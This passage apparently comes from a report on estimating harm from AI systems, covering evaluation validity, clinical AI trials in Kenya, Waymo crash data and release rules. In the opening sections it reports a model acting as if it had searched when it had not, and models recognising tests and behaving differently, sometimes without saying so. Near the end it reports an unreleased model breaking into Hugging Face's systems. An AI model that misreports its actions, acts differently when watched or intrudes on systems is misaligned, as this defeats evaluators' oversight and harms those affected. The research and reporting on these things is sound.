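Every calculation so far assumes that the test resembles real use. The same model can have a different error rate when the mix of questions changes. If a model fails on 1% of ordinary questions and 10% of difficult ones, its overall error rate is 1.45% when 5% of questions are difficult and 2.8% when 20% are.

Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during the life of one model than between one model and its successor, though product updates may explain part of this. Their worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for the answer. The forecast was 21 times too low, and most of the error came from the test setup. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies with different software from the system that serves real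 users. With a perfect copy of the product, their largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold.

Some models can also recognize a test and behave differently during it, according to AAP's February press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to tell tests from real conversations, it labeled at least 98.9% of standard tests as tests, but only about 5% of real conversations. Replayed conversations looked much more like real use than the standard tests did.

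The effect of suspicion on behavior is less clear. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it voiced suspicion of a test and in 39% of the others. If the model suspected every test and no real task, the test would understate the unsafe rate by a factor of 1.6. But the episodes that raise suspicion may differ in other ways, and *SayDo* found that suspicion had no systematic influence on outcomes.

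Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, gave 35 open-weight models the same harmful requests with different framings. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered average compliance from 18% to 13%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12%. Recognizing a test therefore does not shift results in one predictable direction, so an analyst cannot correct for it with a single factor. Checking a model's written reasoning for suspicion is not enough either, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges.

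### Ranges, sensitivity analysis and safety margins

The simplest remedy is to report a range. Random simulations like those behind the epidemic and ransomware estimates can produce one, but they require a full distribution for each factor and an assumption about how the factors depend on one another. Probability bounds analysis requires neither. If each of six factors has a 5% chance of exceeding three times its best guess, the chance that the product exceeds 729 times its best guess is at most 30%, however the errors are related. *Risks for animal and human health*, a European assessment of pollutants in food, used this method and repeated the calculation for every combination of its experts' judgments. However, the bounds this method produces are often too wide to settle a decision.

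The ratio between two models' harms can be more certain than either model's total harm. Exposure, follow-through and severity cancel out of the ratio if the models have the same users and make the same kinds of error. If five of six factors cancel and each model's error rate is uncertain by a factor of 3, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of 3^√2, or about 4.7, compared with about 15 for either model's total harm.

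Sensitivity analysis shows which factor to study next. Suppose five factors are each uncertain by 3x and a sixth by 100x. Their product is uncertain by about 185x. Learning one of the five exactly would reduce this only to 164x, while narrowing the most uncertain factor from 100x to 10x would reduce it to 29x.

Changing one factor at a time can miss the effect of changing several at once. In Righetti's model, raising science graduates' laboratory success to 10% leaves the median below 10,000 deaths a year, and raising their rate of attempts to one per million leaves it below 33,000. Making both changes raises it above 100,000. Sensitivity analysis also cannot show the effect of a factor that the analyst left out of the model.

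Engineers often use a safety margin when the dangers cannot be listed or estimated. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (Gutfraind and Bier, 2025) gives the example of elevators, which engineers build to carry more than the expected load. Analysts could apply a margin to a harm estimate by multiplying it by 15 before comparing it with a limit. That covers the 95th percentile in the example with six independent factors, but not if the errors are positively correlated. Covering the worst case for every factor at once would require a margin of 729.

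Toxicologists have long argued about whether multiplying cautious factors gives a result that is too cautious. *Dispelling urban myths about default uncertainty factors in chemical risk assessment* describes simulations meant to settle the question, but the choice of distribution could change their conclusion.

A large margin can also lead to a worse choice if it applies only to the model. The dosing chatbot from the first example caused an estimated 20 days of illness a year, compared with 30 without it. A regulator who multiplied only the chatbot's figure by 15 would compare 300 days with 30 and reject the chatbot, even though the best estimate is that it prevents illness.

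## Trials and field data: do errors become injuries?

Safety margins allow for factors that nobody has measured well. One is follow-through, which researchers can study by observing people who use AI and checking what happens afterwards. *From model failure to system harm* (2026) argues that such studies should separate the model's advice, the clinician's response and the patient's outcome.

### Physicians with and without AI

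*First, do NOHARM* includes a randomized trial in which 101 US physicians, mostly in internal, family and emergency medicine, each wrote treatment plans for six of the benchmark's cases. For two cases they could use ordinary references but not AI, for two they could chat with GPT-5.4, and for two they could use any tool. Because every physician worked under all three conditions, differences in skill between physicians had little effect on the comparison. The automatic grader that scored the models also scored the 606 plans, weighting errors by severity.

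Physicians wrote better plans when they were allowed to use AI, but they still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. One reason is that they used the AI very little. Only 72 of the 101 physicians messaged the chat assistant they were given, and those who did averaged 1.8 exchanges per case. They also left out many of its good suggestions. Adding all of the assistant's suggestions to the physicians' plans would have produced better plans than either wrote, so the two tended to miss different things.

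The gap was larger between plans written with AI and plans written without it, regardless of which condition the physician was assigned to. That comparison is weaker evidence, because physicians who chose to use AI may have differed from those who did not. The trial also measured only the quality of written plans and involved no patients. Physicians may have left out routine advice they would give in person, in which case the scores exaggerate the harm from omissions.

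Harm in use therefore depends on the person and the model together, so a model's own error rate can be too high or too low as an estimate of it. Suppose a doctor working alone omits a critical drug in 20% of cases and a model omits it in 10%, independently. Both omit it in 2% of cases, and in another 18% the doctor omits it but the model suggests it. The patient goes without the drug in 2% of cases if the doctor accepts all of these suggestions, and in 15.5% if the doctor accepts only a quarter of them. The model's 10% error rate is five times the actual rate in the first situation and about a third below it in the second.

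### How often harmful advice gets through

The best field evidence comes from Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and do not always have a doctor to consult. Penda built AI Consult, a tool in its patient record system that uses a language model to comment on the clinician's notes.

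Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, had physicians review 1,469 visits from July to September 2024. The AI gave actively harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), and 67 of those recommendations (58%) appeared in the clinician's final notes. In 118 visits, the AI's advice fully removed a risk that was in the clinician's first notes. It is unclear whether the benefit outweighed the harm, because the 118 risks removed and the 67 added may differ in severity.

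*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) reports a follow-up review of 67 cases of harmful advice, none of which had injured a patient. The true injury rate could still be as high as 4.4% (at 95% confidence). The decision-tree example of a medical chatbot assumed that 30% of errors go uncaught and that 5% of those injure someone, which gives a follow-through of 1.5%. The Kenyan figures give a range from zero to about 2.5%, so the assumed 1.5% is plausible, but follow-through could also be close to zero. At the upper limit, harmful advice would injure about 2,000 patients per million visits.

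### Fewer errors but similar outcomes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied a newer version of AI Consult in 39,849 visits at 15 Penda clinics. This version checked the notes automatically and showed a green, yellow or red signal. A red signal opened a warning that the clinician had to acknowledge but could overrule. Penda randomly assigned 57 clinicians to have the tool and 49 to work without it. A panel of 108 physicians then rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had used AI.

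The table shows approximate error rates during the main study period, calculated from the published reductions.

| Kind of error | Without AI | With AI | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choosing tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

In the first month, clinicians often ignored the warnings, and the tool reduced history-taking, diagnosis and treatment errors by less than it did later. Penda then coached its staff and showed them how often they left red warnings unresolved. Among clinicians with the tool, the share of visits with an unresolved warning fell from 35–40% to 20%. It stayed near 40% among the others, who could not see the warnings. The number of errors that the same model prevents can therefore depend on how a clinic introduces it.

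The exact error rates are less certain than the difference between the groups. Physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29). OpenAI, whose model the tool used, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The effect on patients was much smaller. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. This difference could be due to chance, and only about 39% of patients answered.

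Patients' reports can also be a poor measure of harm, because an unnecessary antibiotic can look like a success in a telephone survey. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), probably because they felt the clinic had taken their complaint seriously.

Staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, seven of them in the AI group. Each group had one death that reviewers thought the tool might have prevented. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died after the tool issued several red warnings, but it is unclear whether the clinician saw them. Reviewers found no case in which the AI's advice created a new risk, but staff may not have noticed or reported every injury.

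### Trials that measure outcomes

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial at Penda that was designed to measure outcomes. The trial randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days.

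Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic contributed 329 patients to the AI group and only 24 to the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. That is about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, though the true effect could range from 13 fewer to one more.

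The notes did improve. The odds that reviewers considered a treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI. As in the NOHARM trial, clinicians did not use all the good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 AI outputs that carried red warnings and rated 92% safe and appropriate, but clinicians fully followed only 20% and ignored 23%.

Together, the two studies of the newer tool give a rough estimate of how often treatment errors affect patients. Korom and colleagues found about 72 fewer treatment errors per 1,000 visits. If clinicians in the later trial avoided as many errors, and this explains all five avoided treatment failures per 1,000, then about 7% of the avoided errors would have led to treatment failure. Given the uncertainty in the trial's result, the share could be anywhere from zero to 18%. The calculation also ignores the benefit of better diagnoses, so it may overestimate the effect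 of treatment errors.

Better notes might not lead to better health for several reasons. Many infections clear up without the right treatment, and some patients with a good plan cannot afford the medicine or do not take it. Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefit of detecting high blood pressure. Penda already had regular audits and feedback, so the same tool might help more in clinics with lower standards.

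The trial provides little evidence about rare harms. Fourteen patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group died or went to the hospital, and reviewers attributed none of these events to the AI. The confidence interval for the odds of such an event runs from 70% lower with AI to 94% higher. The researchers estimate that detecting a modest difference would take more than 100,000 patients. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) notes that a change in a treatment plan is easier to attribute to AI than a change in the death rate, which has many other causes, but that deaths matter more.

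Another option is to judge the plan by examining the patient instead of reading the notes. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used this design at two Nigerian clinics. Health workers wrote a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. A physician on site examined and treated the same patient, then compared the two plans without knowing which had used AI. Laboratory tests provided a further check for common illnesses. Health workers changed their prescriptions for more than half of the patients, so the AI clearly influenced their decisions. This design can show whether the changes brought the plans closer to what a physician would do, but not what would have happened to patients under the original plan, because the physician treated them.

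### Why incident reports do not give a rate

Databases of AI incidents start with reports of harm that people believe an AI system caused. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate the reports in one such database on 13 kinds of harm, including physical, psychological and financial harm. Each kind is rated on five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. The tracker can reveal kinds of failure that no benchmark covers, but because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harms that build up across many events, such as lost jobs.

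The number of reports can't give us an injury rate, because nobody knows how many uses produced them. Suppose a chatbot draws 20 injury reports one year and 40 the next, while its use triples. Reports per use have fallen by a third. If people also become twice as likely to report an injury, the true injury rate has fallen by two-thirds, even though the number of reports has doubled. MIT warns that the sample is biased because reporting is voluntary. Highly publicized incidents are probably overrepresented, while a patient who follows bad advice at home may never learn that it caused an injury.

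Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, try to rank kinds of harm without estimating rates. They use 816 expert annotations from another incident database, which record the kind of harm and the group affected. They then rank nine groups by how severe they consider harm to each one, from artists (1) to the general public (9). Their index is the area under a curve, which simplifies to

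index = (average rank of the affected groups − 0.5) / 9

Political and economic harm scores highest on the index, at 0.85, followed by physical and psychological harm at 0.73. Financial harm scores lowest, at 0.51. The index does not measure severity, so a death and a bruise count equally if both victims belong to the same group. It also does not account for the number of incidents, so a kind of harm with five reports can rank above one with 500.

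The order of the harms barely changed when Vei and colleagues randomly swapped the ranks of neighboring groups up to five times. Larger changes to the ranking can put the score for political and economic harm anywhere from 0.13 to 0.86. The index may help a regulator who already agrees with the ranking decide which harms to examine first, but it cannot supply any factor in the expected-harm formula.

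### Monitoring harm in hospitals

*From P(doom) to P(harm) in healthcare* (Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker, 2026) proposes a measure that does start from a known number of uses. P(harm) is the probability that a case involving AI ends in an adverse outcome of at least a chosen severity within a chosen period. A hospital would estimate it for one version of a model in one kind of work, using cases checked by independent reviewers and adjusting for how ill the patients were.

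Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker want to detect harm that accumulates through small changes, such as clinicians relying too much on AI or losing skills they no longer practice. They also want to detect faults in one company's model that affect many hospitals at once. They present these dangers as hypotheses to monitor, because much of the evidence so far comes from old records or written test cases.

P(harm) replaces the error rate and follow-through with a single observed frequency, but it still needs a comparison group. If 12 of 1,000 patients treated with AI have a serious complication, P(harm) is 1.2%. If 10 of 1,000 similar patients have one without AI, the AI adds at most 0.2 percentage points. Loaiza-Bonilla and Thaker warn that P(harm) does not show how much harm AI causes unless the hospital has a valid comparison group. A hospital would need about 43,000 patients in each group to have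 an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 1.0% and 1.2%. Hospitals could reach that number by pooling their data, but if they all used the same model, comparing them with one another would not reveal a fault that affected them all.

### Injuries per mile in driverless cars

Analysts can count injuries from driverless cars instead of estimating them from errors. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in five US metropolitan areas, compares its crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver.

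| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| With a serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The second row is based on only about three Waymo crashes, compared with 58 expected from human drivers. Allowing for chance, the true average for Waymo over that distance could be nearly nine, which would still be a reduction of about 85%.

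This comparison is possible because Waymo records every mile and must report even minor crashes to the US road safety regulator. Crash injuries also usually appear soon after the crash, while the effects of bad medical advice may take months to appear. Police records and traffic data provide a crash rate for human drivers in the same cities, which Waymo adjusts for the streets its cars use most.

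Police never hear about roughly 32% of injury crashes, so the human rate still has to be estimated. Waymo raises it using a national average for underreporting, which may not fit each city. Without this correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction 74%, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

In the independent study *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety identified 159 crashes of automated cars that were serious enough for a police report. Waymo's cars were involved in 89 and those of its competitor Cruise in 50. Mileage was available only for Waymo, so the researchers could not calculate crash rates for the other companies, and the counts alone do not show which company was safer. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Waymo had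 68% fewer such crashes per mile than human drivers between 2021 and 2024, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's newer figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin, though they cover a different period and a different kind of crash.

The results apply only to the conditions in which the cars have driven. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped. The totals also combine many versions of the software, so years of safe driving by earlier versions could mask a fault in the latest one.

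A chatbot company could count conversations as easily as Waymo counts miles, but it rarely learns which conversations led to an injury. To find out, researchers would have to follow users over time, or get their consent to link conversations to medical records, and then compare users with similar people who did not use the chatbot. Even then, the evidence would arrive only after release. Human drivers have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new driverless car would have to drive about 14 million miles without a serious crash to show, at 95% confidence, that it was safer than they are.

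## Using harm estimates to decide on release

Field data like Waymo's don't yet exist when a company decides whether to release a new model, so it must rely on estimates. The same estimate can lead to different decisions, depending on the rule the company applies.

### Three release rules

Under a balancing rule, the company releases a model if its expected benefit exceeds its expected harm, both measured against the comparator. Under a ceiling, it releases the model only if the harm stays below a fixed limit, however large the benefit. Under the ALARP rule ("as low as reasonably practicable"), it keeps reducing the harm until the cost of the next measure is too high, which typically means "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) traces ALARP to a British workplace safety law of 1974.

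The medical chatbot from the QALY example shows how these rules can conflict. It lost 150 QALYs per million uses, and an automatic check costing £1 per use halved that loss. Suppose it also gains its users 400 QALYs, a second check would cost another £3 per use, and the ceiling is 50 QALYs lost per million uses.

| Version | QALYs gained | QALYs lost | Cost of the added check | Cost per QALY saved |
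|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 400 | 150 | – | – |
| One check | 400 | 75 | £1 million | £13,300 |
| Two checks | 400 | 45 | £3 million | £100,000 |

Under the balancing rule, the company can release the chatbot with no check, because 400 is more than 150. The ceiling requires both checks. The result under ALARP depends on what "grossly disproportionate" means. If a QALY is worth £30,000, the second check costs 3.3 times the value of the health it saves. A regulator who tolerates a ratio of two would let the company stop after one check, while one who tolerates a ratio of ten would require both. Koessler and colleagues note that critics call ALARP vague and say it can stifle innovation.

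Balancing gives a better answer when the company compares all three versions than when it asks only whether one of them does more good than harm. With the cost of the checks subtracted, the version with one check is worth £8.75 million, compared with £7.5 million for no check and £6.65 million for two.

A ceiling on harm can also let through a model that does more harm than good. A chatbot that gained 10 QALYs and lost 40 would pass any ceiling above 40. The ceiling's unit determines whether total harm can grow with use. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent a safe landing to one per billion flight-hours, so they allow ten times as many such failures when flight-hours increase tenfold. A limit on a chatbot's total harm per year would instead require a more popular chatbot to be safer per use.

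Many industries set a ceiling on risk and also require operators to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators have to meet the ALARP requirement.

Regulators often set separate limits for accidents of different sizes instead of one limit on expected deaths. For example, a regulator could allow an accident that kills at least ten people once in 100 years, but one that kills at least 10,000 only once in a million years. This is stricter about disasters than an expected-value limit, and it does not require estimating the average death toll, which is unstable when damage has a heavy tail.

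AI developers would struggle to show that they meet limits as strict as aviation's. Under the rule for tests without a failure, demonstrating a failure rate below one per billion hours takes about three billion hours of testing. Aircraft engineers avoid such long tests by calculating the overall rate from the failure rates of parts and backup systems. Touzet and colleagues point out that an AI model has no such parts, because its internal structure comes from training rather than from separately designed pieces.

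### The value of further testing

A company can also delay the decision and run more tests. Suppose a medical model has an 80% chance of being beneficial, in which case it will gain 200 QALYs, and a 20% chance of being harmful, in which case it will lose 500. Releasing it now has an expected value of

0.8 × 200 − 0.2 × 500 = 60 QALYs

If the company could learn whether the model was beneficial before deciding, it would release it only if it was. The expected value would then be 0.8 × 200 = 160 QALYs. Perfect information is therefore worth up to 100 QALYs, or £3 million at £30,000 per QALY, and no test of this model can be worth more.

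Real trials make mistakes. Suppose a trial flags 80% of harmful models but also 10% of beneficial ones, and the company releases a model only if it passes. The chance that the model is beneficial and passes is 72%, and the chance that it is harmful and passes is 4%. The expected value is 0.72 × 200 − 0.04 × 500 = 124 QALYs, which is 64 more than without the trial, before subtracting the trial's cost.

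A test is worth nothing if the company would make the same decision whatever the result. If a weaker test flagged 30% of harmful models and 20% of beneficial ones, releasing a flagged model would still do slightly more good than harm on average (0.16 × 200 − 0.06 × 500 = 2). The company would release the model either way, so it should not pay for the test.

Testing is most valuable when the decision is close. In this example, releasing the model breaks even when the chance that it is beneficial is about 71%. Perfect information is then worth 143 QALYs, compared with 25 when the chance is 95%. Murray and colleagues suggest using risk models to find the largest uncertainties and targeting new evaluations at them. But a large uncertainty justifies a test only if the result could change the decision. If a chatbot gains 400 QALYs, for example, finding out whether it loses 10 or 100 would not change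 a decision that weighs gains against losses.

A trial also shortens the time the model is in use. Suppose the model's gains or losses would build up evenly over two years, after which a newer model replaces it. A six-month trial leaves three-quarters of that time, which reduces the expected value from 124 to 93 QALYs. That is still better than the 60 from immediate release, but a trial longer than about a year would reduce the expected value below 60.

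In a staged release, the company gives the model to a small group first and expands access if the results are good. If 10% of users had the model for the first six months, a harmful model would cause a loss of 12.5 QALYs in that time instead of 125. If the company learned as much from these users as from the trial, the expected value would be 94.5 QALYs, slightly more than with the trial, because some people would benefit while the company learned.

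That calculation assumes the company can detect the harm. A rare injury may not occur among the small number of first users, and the company may not hear about one that does. Staged release also requires that the company can withdraw the model, which it can't do once people have downloaded the files.

For deliberate misuse, the choice of first users matters more than their number, because one capable criminal may be enough to cause a disaster. A company can reduce this risk by giving early access only to vetted users. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI lists such "trust-based access" among its safeguards, alongside usage monitoring and resistance to jailbreaks.

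### What regulators and companies do now

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the balance between benefit and risk. The remaining risks must be acceptable when weighed against the benefit to patients. US law requires the Food and Drug Administration to weigh a device's probable health benefit against its probable risk of injury or illness. Neither law sets a general limit on harm, measured in injuries or QALYs. Under ISO 14971, the international standard for medical-device risk management, manufacturers choose their own criteria for acceptable risk.

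The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. A developer can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, a company's plan for managing severe risks. The code also calls on signatories to model those risks, as Touzet and colleagues note. The act requires risk management under such codes to take severity and probability into account.

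California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation.

In May, OpenAI (2026) published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is intended to satisfy both California's law and the EU code. It covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or to $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI's older safety plan, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), uses a much higher bar for "severe harm". Stelling and colleagues quote a third definition, from the AI company xAI.

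| Framework | People harmed | Economic damage |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, for legal compliance (2026) | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion |
| xAI, for misuse | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (2025) | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

A cyberattack that killed 500 people and caused $5 billion in damage would meet the first two definitions but fall below the third. OpenAI says it set a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and that its other safety measures address smaller harms.

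These definitions are incomplete as release rules because they specify how bad an outcome must be but not how likely. A 1% annual chance of an incident that kills 60 people means 10,000 times as many expected deaths as a one-in-a-million chance. The limit to a single incident also leaves out everyday harm. A chatbot that contributed to 60 separate deaths a year would not meet the 50-death definition, but a model that caused one 60-death attack every ten years would, even though its expected death toll is a tenth as high.

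OpenAI bases release decisions mainly on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the "High" biological threshold if, compared with the tools available in 2021, it gives people with basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

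OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) that it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After more tests, it concluded in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model had. With the right tools and access, Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The threshold describes what the model can do and does not include the number of likely attackers or the expected losses.

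*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused about two weeks of training aimed at deployment and made a new monitoring system mandatory for training its most capable models. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. Under ALARP, OpenAI would compare the cost of that extra computing with the expected harm that the monitoring prevents.

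Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August because models were reaching thresholds that mostly date from 2023. An unreleased OpenAI model had also broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The 12 company safety frameworks that Stelling and colleagues reviewed contained little risk modeling in 2025. The reviewers scored each framework on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Meta scored highest on risk modeling at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. No company published the probability and severity of its risk scenarios, and none stated how much risk it would accept in terms of probability multiplied by severity. None set a measurable target for its safeguards against misuse,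 such as a jailbreak success rate below 1%.

These scores measure what companies promise in writing rather than how well they manage risk, so a company with good but unpublished risk models would score badly. The reviewers work for SaferAI, which develops risk models and helped one of the 12 companies write its framework. They also assessed a version of Anthropic's policy that the company replaced in February 2026. But the absence of any published probability is easy to check and does not depend on how the reviewers weighted their criteria.

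OpenAI's 2026 framework goes further than the documents in that review. The company says it estimates the probability and severity of harm from cyberattacks, from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and from loss of control over AI. It will not deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level. However, OpenAI defines its risk tiers by capability, gives no number for the acceptable level, and makes the final decision by "holistic judgment", so outsiders cannot check whether a release met the standard.

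### Setting capability thresholds from risk estimates

Koessler and colleagues argue that companies should use risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, but should not yet base release decisions on those estimates alone. In their proposal, a company or regulator first sets a risk threshold, such as a limit on the probability of an attack that kills a given number of people. Analysts then model how a capability could lead to that harm, and set the capability threshold at the level where the risk would exceed the limit without further safeguards. Evaluators can test a model against this threshold without repeating the full risk estimate for each release.

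The expert study of hacking puzzles shows how this could work. The experts started from a 25% chance that criminals would succeed at one step of an attack. Suppose a regulator will allow AI to raise expected losses by at most a fifth. If nothing else changes, the chance of success can rise to at most 30%. Group A estimated that an AI that can solve the 42-minute puzzle would raise the chance to 42%, which is over the limit. Group B estimated 30% for an AI that can solve the two-hour puzzle, which is just acceptable, and 33% for one that can solve the four-hour puzzle, which is not. The same risk threshold therefore leads to very different capability thresholds, depending on which group's estimates the regulator uses.

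This disagreement supports Koessler and colleagues' view that other evidence should also influence the choice. The calculation is still useful because it makes the reason for a threshold explicit. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without considering how likely that was. Ignoring likelihood can make thresholds too strict, for example when attackers have no access to the model or defenders have improved.

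It can also leave a threshold too lenient when the world changes. In the earlier example with 100 cyberattacks a year, a rise of two percentage points in the success rate added $10 million in losses. If the number of attacks doubles, a $10 million limit allows a rise of only one point. Stelling and colleagues found that 10 of the 12 companies had almost no commitment to track such outside changes.

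Koessler and colleagues see several advantages in risk thresholds. The thresholds are defined in terms of the harm society cares about, and they allow the same standard for different dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. If a company sets them in advance, it cannot decide after seeing an estimate that the risk was acceptable all along. The main disadvantage is that estimates of AI risk are still unreliable. For example, the 90% range of Righetti's estimate of deaths from epidemic terrorism with AI spans a factor of about 250, which is wide enough to contain many possible thresholds.

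Touzet and colleagues propose using the estimates more directly. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the risk models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance before certifying a release. This seems workable for harms that researchers can count, such as injuries from driverless cars. The case for capability thresholds is stronger for rare catastrophes, because evaluators can test an AI model's abilities but cannot observe how often it would lead to a disaster.

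### Objections to deciding by expected harm

A common objection is false precision, since a loss of 150 QALYs looks like a measurement even if most of the factors behind it are guesses. One remedy is to report how wrong the estimate would have to be to change the decision. The chatbot with no check gains 400 QALYs, so under balancing the decision changes only if the harm is more than 2.7 times the estimate. The decision is fairly secure if the harm is uncertain by a factor of two, but the estimate is too imprecise to decide release if the harm is uncertain by a factor of 15, as in the earlier example with six factors.

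Companies could also manipulate the calculation. In the comparison of models A and B, a developer could make either model look safer by choosing a severity weight above or below 6.9. Small changes to several factors are harder to notice. Lowering each of five factors by 20% reduces the estimated harm by two-thirds, even though each new value may be defensible. Koessler and colleagues warn that a fixed risk threshold strengthens the incentive to manipulate estimates, because a low enough estimate lets the company proceed. Fixing the weights before testing and publishing results for a range of weights would make manipulation harder, but a company could still choose favorable values for exposure or follow-through, which outsiders can rarely check.

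For that reason, many critics do not want developers to estimate their own harms. At OpenAI, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, top management can reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decisions. Stelling and colleagues found that seven of the 12 companies' frameworks did not mention internal audits, and that none promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. But developers have the best access to their models and usage data, so excluding them would make the estimates worse. Giving outside experts access to the same data would be a better solution.

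OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 16, 2026) that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. The rules for these assessments cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors examine whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards and monitoring work. Their findings could improve some of the factors in a harm estimate, but a full estimate would also need data on users and victims.

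Companies can also make their contribution look small by choosing a favorable baseline. According to Stelling and colleagues, OpenAI's framework and the version of Anthropic's that they reviewed let the company take competitors' practices into account when judging its safeguards. Suppose the first company to release a model raises annual losses from cybercrime from $50 million to $60 million. A second company with an equally capable model might add almost nothing, because criminals already have the first. Each later company could truthfully report a small increase, even though losses remain $10 million higher than before the first release. A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2021, avoids this problem but can block a release that would make little difference.

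Expected totals also don't show who gains and who loses. A coding model might be worth $300 million a year to its users and cost hospitals $100 million through ransomware attacks. It passes the balancing rule, although the hospitals may never have used it. In principle, the users could compensate the hospitals and still be better off, but that helps the hospitals only if someone makes the users pay. Even then, money cannot fully make up for a patient's death.

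Regulators can set separate limits to protect the people a decision would make worse off. US oil and gas facilities must meet stricter risk thresholds for vulnerable people in places such as schools, hospitals and prisons. A limit on each person's risk has a similar effect. Suppose a project would save 50 lives a year but expose 1,000 other people to a 1% annual risk of death. On average, it would prevent 40 more deaths a year than it caused, but a limit of 1 in 10,000 per person would forbid it.

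Others object that some rights should not be traded against benefits. On this view, a police system that led to unlawful imprisonment would be unacceptable even if it prevented enough crime to offset the harm. A decision-maker can accommodate this objection by first excluding options that violate such rights, then comparing the rest by expected harm. The AI Act similarly bans certain practices outright.

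This works well for practices that a law can name, but less well for accidental harm. Almost any widely used technology has some chance of killing someone, so an absolute right not to be put at risk of death would forbid cars and many medicines. Consent can justify some of these risks, as when a patient agrees to an operation, but the victims of a cyberattack have not agreed to the risk.

Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power and aviation, combine probability estimates with firm guarantees against certain unacceptable events. They recommend the same for AI. Engineers cannot yet give such guarantees for models whose inner workings they do not understand, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI systems whose safety can be proved.
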